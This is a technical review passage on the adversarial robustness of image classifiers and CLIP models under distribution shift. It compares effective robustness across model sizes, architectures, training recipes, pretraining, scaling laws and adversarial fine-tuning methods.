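Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have a higher AER under dataset shift. They base this on the average of the three model families, which rises by only 0.2 points from the smallest networks to the largest. The rise comes from the ConvNeXts, and a drop in the ResNets' AER offsets more than half of the ConvNeXts' gain.

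The ConvNeXts also differ in training length. Singh and colleagues trained ConvNeXt-S for 50 passes through the data, and ConvNeXt-B once for 50 passes and once for 250. ConvNeXt-B's accuracies in the size series match the longer run. After 50 passes, it had 54.4% ID robust accuracy, so about half of its advantage over ConvNeXt-S comes from longer training.

Other networks on the ImageNet leaderboard provide a rough check. Calculated from the same fitted line, the AER of the ConvNeXts that Liu and colleagues trained rises from +0.1 for the small version to +0.3 and +0.6 for the larger ones. The AER of their Swin transformers goes from +0.2 to −0.1, then to +0.3. AER therefore rises with size in ConvNeXts from two teams, but the rise is small and isn't a general effect of having more parameters.

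Under threat shift, AER falls as model size increases in all three families. Robust accuracy against the six new attacks rises, but by only 0.3 points for the WideResNets and 1.1 for the ConvNeXts. The extra capacity mostly helps against the attack used in training.

### Architecture or training recipe?

ViT-B, a plain vision transformer, and XCiT-M12, a hybrid of transformer and convolutional network, have almost identical ID robust accuracy on ImageNet but are 3.3 points apart on shifted images. The table also includes two other networks with similar ID results. The AER values for all but the first network are calculated from the fitted line.

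| Network | Training | ID robust accuracy | OOD robust accuracy | AER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (Liu and colleagues) | 3 attack steps, 300 passes, heavy augmentation | 45.9% | 18.0% | +1.5 |
| XCiT-M12 | 1 attack step, 110 passes, mild augmentation | 45.8% | 14.7% | −1.7 |
| Swin-B (EasyRobust toolkit) | 3 attack steps, 90 passes | 46.5% | 15.4% | −1.5 |
| ViT-M (Singh and colleagues) | 2 attack steps, 50 passes, heavy augmentation | 47.3% | 19.0% | +1.8 |

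The plain transformer design may explain the gap, since Li and colleagues report that ViT has the highest AER of the architectures they tested. But ViT-B and XCiT-M12 also differ in nearly everything else. ViT-B was trained against a stronger attack, for almost three times as long, and on more heavily altered images. Pretraining on extra data probably doesn't explain the gap, because the results for this ViT-B match those that Liu and colleagues give for a network trained from scratch. Size doesn't explain it either, because XCiT-L12 is larger than ViT-B and has 47.9% ID robust accuracy but only 15.8% on shifted images.

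XCiT-M12 uses the recipe by Debenedetti and others, which makes networks unusually weak under Gaussian and shot noise, but this weakness can explain only part of the gap between it and ViT-B. An average ImageNet model has about 17% robust accuracy under each kind of noise, and each kind makes up one thirtieth of the overall score, so losing all robustness to both would lower the score by only about 1.1 points. ViT-B also classifies more of the shifted images correctly without an attack than XCiT-M12 does (39.9% against 37.0%), and a larger share of those remain correct under attack (45% against 40%).

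The training recipe affects the AER of a given architecture. The Swin-B in the table has an AER of −1.5, while the Swin-B that Liu and colleagues trained for longer, with heavy augmentation, has an AER of −0.1. Its robust accuracy is 56.3% ID and 21.5% on shifted images.

The fairest comparison of architectures comes from Singh and colleagues, who trained transformers and ConvNeXts of similar size with the same recipe and a convolutional stem in both:

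| Size and training | Network | ID robust accuracy | OOD robust accuracy | AER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 300 passes | ViT-S | 48.5% | 17.8% | +0.1 |
| Small, 300 passes | ConvNeXt-T | 49.5% | 18.0% | −0.3 |
| Large, 250 passes | ViT-B | 54.9% | 21.8% | +0.9 |
| Large, 250 passes | ConvNeXt-B | 56.2% | 21.8% | +0.3 |

The transformer's advantage in AER shrinks to between 0.3 and 0.6 points, and its robust accuracy on shifted images is no higher than the ConvNeXt's. Plain ViTs without the convolutional stem seem to have a larger advantage. In the set by Liu and colleagues, ViT-B is 1.2 points further above the line than ConvNeXt-B. But ConvNeXt-B still classifies more of the shifted images correctly under attack (21.7%, compared with 18.0% for ViT-B), because its ID robust accuracy is ten points higher.

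An improvement in ID robust accuracy can also carry over poorly to shifted data within one architecture. A plain ViT-B from Singh and colleagues has 48.3% robust accuracy on the original images and 20.4% on the shifted ones. Their ViT-B with a convolutional stem scores 6.6 points higher on the original images but only 1.3 points higher on the shifted ones, less than half the gain the linear trend predicts.

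### Better use of the same images

A better training recipe can raise ID robust accuracy as much as a larger network does. Singh and colleagues improved the training of a small ConvNeXt-T step by step without changing its size or its training set, the standard ImageNet set of about 1.2 million images.

| Training of ConvNeXt-T | ID robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random initial weights, random cropping, 50 passes | 37.1% |
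| Initial weights from an ordinarily trained network | 41.6% |
| Heavy augmentation added | 46.5% |
| 300 passes instead of 50 | 48.6% |

The ordinarily trained network in the second row has no useful robustness of its own, but it classifies clean images well, which makes the first stages of adversarial training much easier. Heavy augmentation depends on this initialization. When Singh and colleagues tried it on a ConvNeXt with random initial weights, training failed.

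The three changes together add 11.5 points. Going from ConvNeXt-T to ConvNeXt-B, which is three times larger, adds 6.9 points when both have a convolutional stem and train for 50 passes. Liu and colleagues found something similar for Swin transformers. Augmentation, softened labels and averaged weights raised the small version's accuracy from 48.7% to 55.6%, and quadrupling the model's size then raised accuracy to 62.3%.

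Singh and colleagues attacked only the original ImageNet images, so their experiments don't show how each step affects AER. If the steps move ConvNeXt-T along the ImageNet line, the 11.5 points correspond to about 5.6 points on shifted images.

### Pretraining on ImageNet-21K

ImageNet-21K is a larger version of ImageNet, with 14 million images in about 21,000 classes. Pretraining on it makes ordinary networks much more accurate on shifted images. Liu and colleagues measured this in ARES-Bench, their comparison of 55 ImageNet models. These are some of the clean accuracies for ConvNeXt-L:

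| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.3% | 41.3% | 27.1% | 53.5% |
| Ordinary, after pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 86.6% | 59.8% | 30.6% | 64.2% |
| Adversarial | 78.1% | 14.1% | 17.7% | 59.4% |

Liu and colleagues conclude from results like these that a given architecture has a trade-off between adversarial robustness and "natural robustness", their term for accuracy on unattacked images, averaged over ten test sets including the original one. Adversarial training lowers this average from 51.0% to 44.4% for ConvNeXt-L. The effect depends on the shift, since accuracy rises on the artistic renditions of ImageNet-R. Some architectures are also exceptions, such as ViT-B, whose average rises from 35.8% to 39.1%.

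This trade-off is consistent with the linear trend in robust accuracy, because it compares an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one, while the trend compares adversarially trained networks with each other. Among the adversarially trained networks in ARES-Bench, accuracy under attack rises with average accuracy on unattacked images. Swin-L is highest on both measures, and ResNet-50 is near the bottom on both.

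A developer might hope to combine the benefits by pretraining on ImageNet-21K and then training adversarially on ImageNet. Liu and colleagues tried several starting points:

| Network | Initial weights | Clean accuracy | ID robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | Random | 76.6% | 57.3% |
| Swin-B | Ordinary training on ImageNet-21K | 77.5% | 57.4% |
| Swin-B | SimMIM (predicting hidden parts of images) | 77.2% | 55.9% |
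| ViT-B | Random | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ViT-B | CLIP (matching images with captions) | 69.0% | 42.8% |

Pretraining on ImageNet-21K made training faster. After 100 passes, the network was about as robust as one trained from scratch for 300. But pretraining hardly changed the final result, and with 1,000 test images, a difference of 0.1 points is a single image. Singh and colleagues also found no consistent benefit. Replacing weights from ordinary ImageNet training with weights from ImageNet-21K changed ID robust accuracy by −0.4 to +0.2 points.

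Pretraining could still help on shifted images even if ID robust accuracy stays the same. Liu and colleagues observed that clean accuracy fell when adversarial training began and then partly recovered. They interpret this as forgetting, but some of what the network learned from the larger collection may survive. Attacking the first two Swin-B networks in the table on the same shifted images would test this. Their ID robust accuracy is nearly equal, so any clear difference in robust accuracy on those images would be a difference in AER.

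A similar test on CIFAR-10 would need more care. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned an adversarially trained ImageNet network on CIFAR-10 and reached 58.2% robust accuracy at 8/255. But the CINIC-10 test images come from ImageNet, so such a network's training data may include some of them, or very similar images.

### Billions of images without adversarial training

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 networks whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Their networks and attacks are very different from those in OODRobustBench, so the study may not show how scale affects the robust accuracy measured there. The networks had ordinary, self-supervised or image-text training instead of adversarial training. The attackers couldn't use the network's gradients but could change an image by any amount.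 The attacks included coloured geometric masks and pasted objects, and the study also counts the corruptions of ImageNet-C and the artistic renditions of ImageNet-R as attacks.

The main measure is the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that the network gets wrong after the change. Averaged over six kinds of attack, it followed

attack success rate = 55.53 − 3.16 × log₁₀(number of training images),

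in percent. Ten times as many images therefore lower the rate by about 3 points. Over the whole range, from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, the predicted rate falls from 36% to 23%. A separate fit gives a much larger effect for model size, 13.4 points for ten times as many parameters. Neither fit isolates its cause, because the networks with more training data also tended to be larger (a correlation of 0.59).

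The kind of data mattered as well. DINOv2-G, a self-supervised network trained on a carefully selected set of images, had the lowest success rate, 10.3%. Two SigLIP networks did slightly worse despite training on about 155 times as many images. Many CLIP networks did worse than expected from the size of their training sets, which Zimmerli and colleagues attribute to the lower quality of image-text pairs collected from the web.

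These results support the finding in ARES-Bench that larger and better training datasets help ordinary networks handle unusual images. They provide little evidence about robustness to worst-case ℓ∞ attacks, since a network can handle fog and drawings well and still fail under a gradient-based attack, as CARD-Deck does on CIFAR-10.

Zimmerli and colleagues also fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on images with geometric masks. The networks became robust to masks of other shapes but not to masks in new colours.

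### A scaling law for robust accuracy

Bartoldson and colleagues provide the best evidence on how robust accuracy grows with compute. They derived the first scaling laws for adversarial training by training WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. The images came from seven versions of image generators, whose quality they measured by FID, a score for how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones. An FID of 0 would be perfect, and the seven versions ranged from 1.65 to 35.54.

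Their main formula for the loss L on attacked test images is

L = A / N^α + B(1 + FID)^ζ / D^β + E(1 + FID)^ε.

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. The third term is the loss that remains however large both become. Better images reduce the second and third terms, so poor synthetic data raise this minimum loss. The formula also predicted the results for two image generators that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit.

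The law shows how to divide a compute budget. Training cost is roughly proportional to N × D, so a larger network leaves room for fewer images. Minimising L under a fixed budget gives

N ∝ compute^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ compute^(α/(α+β)).

The fitted exponents are 0.48 for network size and 0.52 for the number of images, so with ten times the compute, a developer should use a network about 3.0 times as large and 3.3 times as many images. For the generator that makes the worst images, a simpler fit gives a network 5.4 times as large and only 1.9 times as many images, because adding more bad images helps little.

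By this standard, the BDM network at the top of the OODRobustBench leaderboard was too large for its training set. With the same training compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million and raised AutoAttack accuracy from 70.7% to 71.6%. With more compute, their largest network, a WideResNet-94-16, reached 73.7%. A series that varies only network size, like the three above, can therefore understate the gains from increasing network size and data together.

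The law predicts that ID robust accuracy would level off near 90%, close to the human average, even with unlimited perfect synthetic images. On the images that fooled the network, people were about 25 points more accurate before the attack than after it, so the attack had clearly made those images harder for them as well. The network and most of the people chose the same wrong class for 39% of the images that no longer fit their labels. Leaving out all such images would raise the network's score from 73.7% to 79.5%.

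### What more compute would buy on shifted images

Bartoldson and colleagues attacked only the original CIFAR-10 test set, but the trend line gives an estimate for shifted images. For CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, it predicts:

| Network | Training compute, operations | ID robust accuracy | OOD, from the line | Loss, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | over 10²¹ | 73.7% | 47.1% | 26.6 |
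| Hypothetical network at human level | about 10³⁰ | 90% | 58.7% | 31.3 |

Reaching human-level robust accuracy would take up to a billion times as much compute as training the WideResNet-94-16. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced graphics processors. Robust accuracy on shifted images would rise by less than 12 percentage points. On average, each tenfold increase in compute would add about 1.8 points on the original images and 1.3 on the shifted ones, with earlier increases adding more than later ones. Better algorithms could considerably reduce the compute needed, since the scaling law describes only one way of training one type of network.

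If the trend is straight on the probit scale instead, the loss would fall to about 24 points.

The estimate also assumes that scale keeps moving networks along the line. The WideResNet series supports this for model size, and the small effect of extra training images on AER supports it for data. A plausible reason is that a generator that imitates CIFAR-10 provides more pictures of the same kind, but few in fog or in the style of a drawing. Bartoldson and colleagues trained 233 combinations of network and dataset. Attacking those networks on the shifted test sets would show how more parameters, more images and better images each affect AER.

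Web-scale collections are more varied than synthetic copies of CIFAR-10, so they are more likely to raise a network's robust accuracy on shifted images above the line. The ImageNet model trained on such data would be a good test, since its ID robust accuracy is well above 62%. For a network with 70% ID robust accuracy, the ImageNet line predicts about 28% on shifted images. A result several points higher would be the first strong sign that more varied data reduce the loss itself.

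## Are adversarially trained image-text models robust on shifted images?

Image-text models learn from hundreds of millions to billions of captioned web pictures, so they can help test whether more varied training data reduce the loss of robust accuracy under shift. The evidence is encouraging but limited. One model trained adversarially on web data from the start has far higher robust accuracy on unusual pictures than the linear trend predicts. Models made robust using ImageNet after their initial training stay much closer to the trend.

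### How CLIP classifies images

The best-known image-text model is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn pictures and sentences into lists of numbers called embeddings. The similarity s_ij of picture i and sentence j is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings.

CLIP learned from over 400 million images with captions. Each training step takes a batch of pairs and increases the similarity of each image to its own caption relative to the other captions. As Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, write it, the loss for image i is

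−log [ exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ) ],

where the sum runs over all captions in the batch and τ controls how much small differences in similarity count. The full loss averages this with the same expression for captions, each of which must find its image.

CLIP can then classify images without training on the specific classes, which researchers call zero-shot classification. The user writes a sentence for each class, such as "This is a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the class whose sentence is most similar to the image. If the similarity is 0.30 for "dog" and 0.20 for "cat", and τ is 0.05, CLIP gives "dog" a probability of 88%.

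CLIP became the main exception to the linear trend in clean accuracy. One large version has 76.6% clean accuracy on ImageNet, 77.5% on ImageNet-A and 71.7% on ObjectNet. The ordinarily trained ConvNeXt-L in ARES-Bench scores higher on ImageNet but 36 points lower on ImageNet-A and 45 points lower on ObjectNet. The usual explanation is that CLIP's training images, which come from the web, include many more styles, viewpoints and settings than ImageNet does.

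### What counts as in-distribution?

Unlike a network trained on ImageNet, CLIP has no obvious in-distribution test set, because its training data include paintings, toys and sketches as well as ordinary photographs. ImageNet is therefore just another test set for CLIP, and a drawing may be no further from CLIP's training data than a photograph.

AER, a model's distance from the robust trend line, is harder to interpret when only some of the models being compared were trained on ImageNet. Training on ImageNet can raise a model's ImageNet score without helping it much on other datasets. This raises the score that the trend line predicts for the model on those datasets, which lowers its AER. A model that never trained on ImageNet doesn't get this boost, so its AER may be high partly because its ImageNet score is modest.

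Zero-shot testing adds two further complications. CLIP chooses only among the class names that the tester supplies, so ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, with 200 classes each, are easier in this respect than ImageNet, with 1,000. The tester can also adapt the sentences to the shift, which gives CLIP information that a conventional ImageNet classifier doesn't get. Xing and colleagues use "This is an artistic rendering of" for ImageNet-R and "This is a sketch of" for ImageNet-Sketch, a set of 50,000 black-and-white drawings.

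### Making CLIP robust afterwards

The original CLIP has no useful robustness to worst-case attacks. Retraining it from scratch with attacks would be very expensive, so most researchers fine-tune its image encoder on attacked ImageNet pictures instead. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) sets out the two basic methods side by side.

TeCoA, by Mao and others, uses ImageNet's labels. For each image, the attack searches for the perturbation that most reduces the probability of the sentence naming the correct class, and training adjusts the image encoder to raise that probability. This is ordinary adversarial training with CLIP's text embeddings in place of a final layer.

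FARE, by Schlarmann and others, needs no labels. It minimises

max over δ of ‖g₀(x) − g(x + δ)‖²,

where g₀ is the original image encoder and g the one in training. The attacker pushes the embedding of the picture as far as possible from its original position, and training pulls it back. If this worked perfectly, the new encoder would treat every attacked picture as the old one treated the clean picture, and all of CLIP's other abilities would survive.

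TeCoA and FARE both greatly reduce clean accuracy on some shifted images. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) compared versions of CLIP fine-tuned with a limit of 4/255. On ImageNet-A, clean accuracy fell from 70.8% to 19.8% with TeCoA and to 23.7% with FARE. On ImageNet itself, it fell by only 0.6 points with TeCoA and 4.7 points with FARE.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned models overfit to ImageNet, whose pictures are less varied than CLIP's original data. A TeCoA model trained with the smaller limit of 2/255 fits this explanation well, because it gained 4.6 points of clean accuracy on ImageNet but lost 38 on ImageNet-A. Xing and colleagues tested fine-tuning without attacks on 100,000 pictures. ImageNet pictures raised accuracy on ImageNet from 59.8% to 67.2% but lowered the average on 14 other datasets from 62.0% to 60.5%. Web pictures left both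 almost unchanged. So fine-tuning on ImageNet does some harm by itself, but little compared with a loss of about 50 points, most of which probably comes from combining narrow data with attacks.

### Adversarial training from the start

Wang and colleagues also built ΔCLIP, whose image encoder they trained on attacked images throughout. They first trained the text encoder on clean data and froze it. They then perturbed images to match the wrong captions and trained the image encoder to match them to the right ones. The data came from DataComp-1B, a dataset collected from the web. Half the captions were original and half were machine-written.

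To save compute, most of the training used small pictures and weak attacks:

| Stage | Picture width, pixels | PGD steps | Attack limit | Training samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 2 | 224 | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million |
| 3 | 336 | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million |

ΔCLIP comes in a single size, H/14. The letters B, L, H and g stand for increasingly large vision transformers, and the number is the width of the image patches in pixels. Training took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU processors.

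The next table compares ΔCLIP with the L/14 models fine-tuned at 4/255. Each pair of numbers gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy at 4/255, in percent. Wang and colleagues measured robust accuracy on 1,000 random images from each test set, using two strong versions of PGD similar to those in AutoAttack.

| Test set | Original CLIP, clean | TeCoA | FARE | ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.5 | 74.9 / 42.5 | 70.8 / 35.4 | 74.8 / 60.0 |
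| ImageNet-V2 | 69.8 | 64.1 / 30.6 | 62.2 / 23.3 | 66.7 / 49.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 87.8 | 74.4 / 41.9 | 80.2 / 40.7 | 91.3 / 81.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 59.6 | 54.2 / 34.3 | 56.7 / 30.9 | 68.3 / 57.4 |
| ObjectNet | 68.9 | 39.6 / 13.1 | 43.9 / 9.7 | 63.3 / 42.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 70.8 | 19.8 / 3.0 | 23.7 / 2.6 | 46.1 / 21.6 |

ΔCLIP and TeCoA have nearly the same clean accuracy on ImageNet, but under attack on ObjectNet, ΔCLIP classifies more than three times as many images correctly. ΔCLIP keeps 72% of its ImageNet robust accuracy on ObjectNet, while TeCoA keeps 31%. On ImageNet-A, ΔCLIP keeps 36% and TeCoA keeps 7%. On ImageNet-R, ΔCLIP's robust accuracy is 136% of its ImageNet robust accuracy, which is possible only because ImageNet isn't an in-distribution test set for this model and ImageNet-R has fewer classes.

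ΔCLIP recognises more of the shifted pictures than TeCoA does, but this explains only part of its lead. Of the ObjectNet pictures that each model classifies correctly without an attack, about 68% remain correct under attack for ΔCLIP, against 33% for TeCoA. On ImageNet, the shares are 80% and 57%.

ΔCLIP's clean accuracy on ImageNet-A is still well below that of the original CLIP. Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI's private training data seem to give the original an advantage on this test set. A CLIP model trained without attacks on a public web collection has 46.5% accuracy, about the same as ΔCLIP. Training on web data also doesn't help on every test set. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, ΔCLIP's robust accuracy is 5.0%, below FARE's 11.1%.

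### The old line or a higher one?

Where they can be compared directly, the fine-tuned models lie close to the trend for conventional ImageNet networks. The average ImageNet model in OODRobustBench has about 42% robust accuracy on ImageNet, about 30% on ImageNet-V2 and about 1% on ImageNet-A. TeCoA has 42.5% on ImageNet, 30.6% on ImageNet-V2 and 3.0% on ImageNet-A.

ΔCLIP has almost the same robust accuracy on ImageNet as Swin-L (59.8%). At this level, the linear trend for existing methods predicts about 45% on ImageNet-V2 and less than 2% on ImageNet-A, but ΔCLIP reaches 49.4% and 21.6%. Even at 100% on ImageNet, the trend would give only 2% or 3% on ImageNet-A.

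A second comparison avoids differences between test procedures. Wang and colleagues tested four fine-tuned models, TeCoA and FARE with training limits of 2/255 and 4/255. A least-squares line through these four models predicts what a fine-tuned model with ΔCLIP's 60.0% on ImageNet would achieve elsewhere:

| Test set | Slope, four fine-tuned models | Slope, OODRobustBench | Predicted at 60.0% | ΔCLIP |
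|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 42.5% | 49.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 0.66 | 0.57 | 54.2% | 81.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.49 | – | 43.4% | 57.4% |
| ObjectNet | 0.32 | 0.30 | 17.9% | 42.9% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.07 | 0.02 | 4.1% | 21.6% |

The slopes for the fine-tuned models are similar to those in OODRobustBench, which suggests that fine-tuned image-text models follow much the same trend as conventional networks. ΔCLIP is 7 to 27 points above the new lines. The smallest and least certain gap is on ImageNet-V2, whose pictures are most like ImageNet's. With 1,000 pictures, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the lines extend 17 points beyond the best fine-tuned model. These uncertainties are too small to explain the gaps of 14 points or more on the other sets.

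ΔCLIP has the highest robust accuracy on all six test sets, so its high position isn't just a result of a modest ImageNet score. But a single model can't establish a second line. Other models trained this way might lie on a parallel line, converge with the old line or scatter widely, and five models in total are too few to settle any correlation. Training ΔCLIP in several sizes and on different amounts of data, then attacking every version on the same images, would show whether they form a line. All the shifts in the table are natural, so corrupted images also need testing, especially those with fog or low contrast.

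It is also unclear which part of ΔCLIP's training matters most. Besides its broader data, ΔCLIP has a larger network, larger images, a stronger final attack, machine-written captions and an extra captioning loss. Size alone probably contributes little. Abad Rocamora and colleagues applied FARE to several sizes of CLIP with a limit of 2/255, and robust accuracy on ImageNet was 47.6% for L/14, 48.4% for H/14 and 41.8% for the even larger g/14, which they trained with smaller batches. However, these models started from different versions of CLIP, and the paper doesn't report results on shifted images. The best test would be to train ΔCLIP twice in the same way, once on web data and once on ImageNet alone.

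### Fine-tuning on web data

Fine-tuning an existing CLIP on web data takes less compute. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned their model, AdvFLYP, on one million image-caption pairs with the same type of loss used to train CLIP. Two penalties keep the embeddings and predictions for attacked images close to those for clean images and to the original model's. They compared AdvFLYP with PMG-AFT, a version of TeCoA that also penalises departures from the original CLIP and uses the 1.2 million ImageNet images.

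The next table lists their results with those of two other groups. All the models are small B/32 models, and the figures are robust accuracies in percent. The figures are comparable only within a pair, because the attacks and training differ.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Attack | ImageNet | -R | -Sketch | ObjectNet | -A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMG-AFT | ImageNet | PGD, 1/255 | 39.4 | 41.0 | 25.1 | 9.6 | 3.0 |
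| AdvFLYP | Web pairs | PGD, 1/255 | 31.2 | 42.5 | 25.4 | 10.7 | 4.0 |
| FARE | ImageNet | Two AutoAttack versions of PGD, 4/255 | 10.7 | 11.4 | 8.7 | – | – |
| LORE | ImageNet | Two AutoAttack versions of PGD, 4/255 | 17.8 | 16.4 | 11.7 | – | – |
| TGA-ZSR | Tiny-ImageNet | PGD, 1/255 (not stated for -R) | 21.1 | 26.5 | – | – | – |
| SAFT-L | Tiny-ImageNet | PGD, 1/255 (not stated for -R) | 22.7 | 29.7 | – | – | – |

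AdvFLYP shows how misleading AER can be for these models. Its robust accuracy is 8.3 points lower than PMG-AFT's on ImageNet and 1.0 point higher on average across the four shifted sets. On a line with a slope of 0.5, a model that loses 8.3 points on ImageNet should lose about 4 on shifted images, so AdvFLYP would get an AER about 5 points higher than PMG-AFT's. Its average retention is also much higher, 66% against 50%, even though its robust accuracy on shifted images is only one point higher. Most of the difference in AER comes from PMG-AFT's advantage on ImageNet, the dataset it was trained on.

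The captions may matter as much as the pictures. Xing and colleagues used another model to caption every ImageNet picture, then fine-tuned CLIP on these pairs with the same kind of loss as AdvFLYP. Average robust accuracy on 14 other datasets was 33.9% for PMG-AFT, 36.9% for the captioned ImageNet pictures and 37.7% for AdvFLYP. About four fifths of AdvFLYP's gain over PMG-AFT therefore appeared without any web pictures. Web pictures could still greatly benefit a model like ΔCLIP, which saw several thousand times as many samples. Increasing AdvFLYP's web data from 100,000 to one million pairs raised its average robust accuracy under PGD from 33.7% to 39.2%.

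*LORE* (Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues, 2025) also trains on ImageNet pictures but improves on FARE's training method. It requires the embedding of each clean picture to stay within a set distance of its original embedding, and a small extra network sets the strength of this constraint for each picture. In the table, LORE has higher robust accuracy than FARE on all three test sets, but its retention on ImageNet-R is lower (92% against 107%).

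Khodabandeh and colleagues trained both methods with limits of 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255. Under attack at 2/255, the six models lie close to a line, with an R² of 0.98 for ImageNet-R against ImageNet and 0.92 for ImageNet-Sketch. All six start from the same CLIP network and use closely related training methods, so, like the early RobustBench models, they are weak evidence for a general trend. They do suggest that better fine-tuning on ImageNet moves a model along a line.

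### Can the attacks be trusted?

*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents SAFT-L, which trains against attacks on several descriptions of each class, such as "a domesticated canine", instead of a single sentence. SAFT-L is unrelated to the sparse fine-tuning method SAFT. It builds on TGA-ZSR, which encourages the image encoder to attend to the parts of a picture that match the class name. SAFT-L's result on ImageNet-R is 3.2 points better than TGA-ZSR's.

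The evidence for TGA-ZSR's robustness is contradictory. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned it on ImageNet and measured an average robust accuracy of 37.9% under PGD but 0.07% under AutoAttack, both at 1/255. A gap this large usually means that PGD failed to find adversarial examples that exist. But Zhang and colleagues report 28.9% under AutoAttack for a version fine-tuned on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller dataset. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (Lu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports 30.5%, also with Tiny-ImageNet. The difference might come from the training data or from an error in one of the evaluations. Running the same AutoAttack code on all three sets of weights would settle this. Until then, SAFT-L's figure for ImageNet-R is weak evidence of where robust image-text models lie relative to the line.

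Defences that alter the image at test time need separate evaluation, because attacking only the classifier leaves out the alteration, which a well-informed attacker would take into account.
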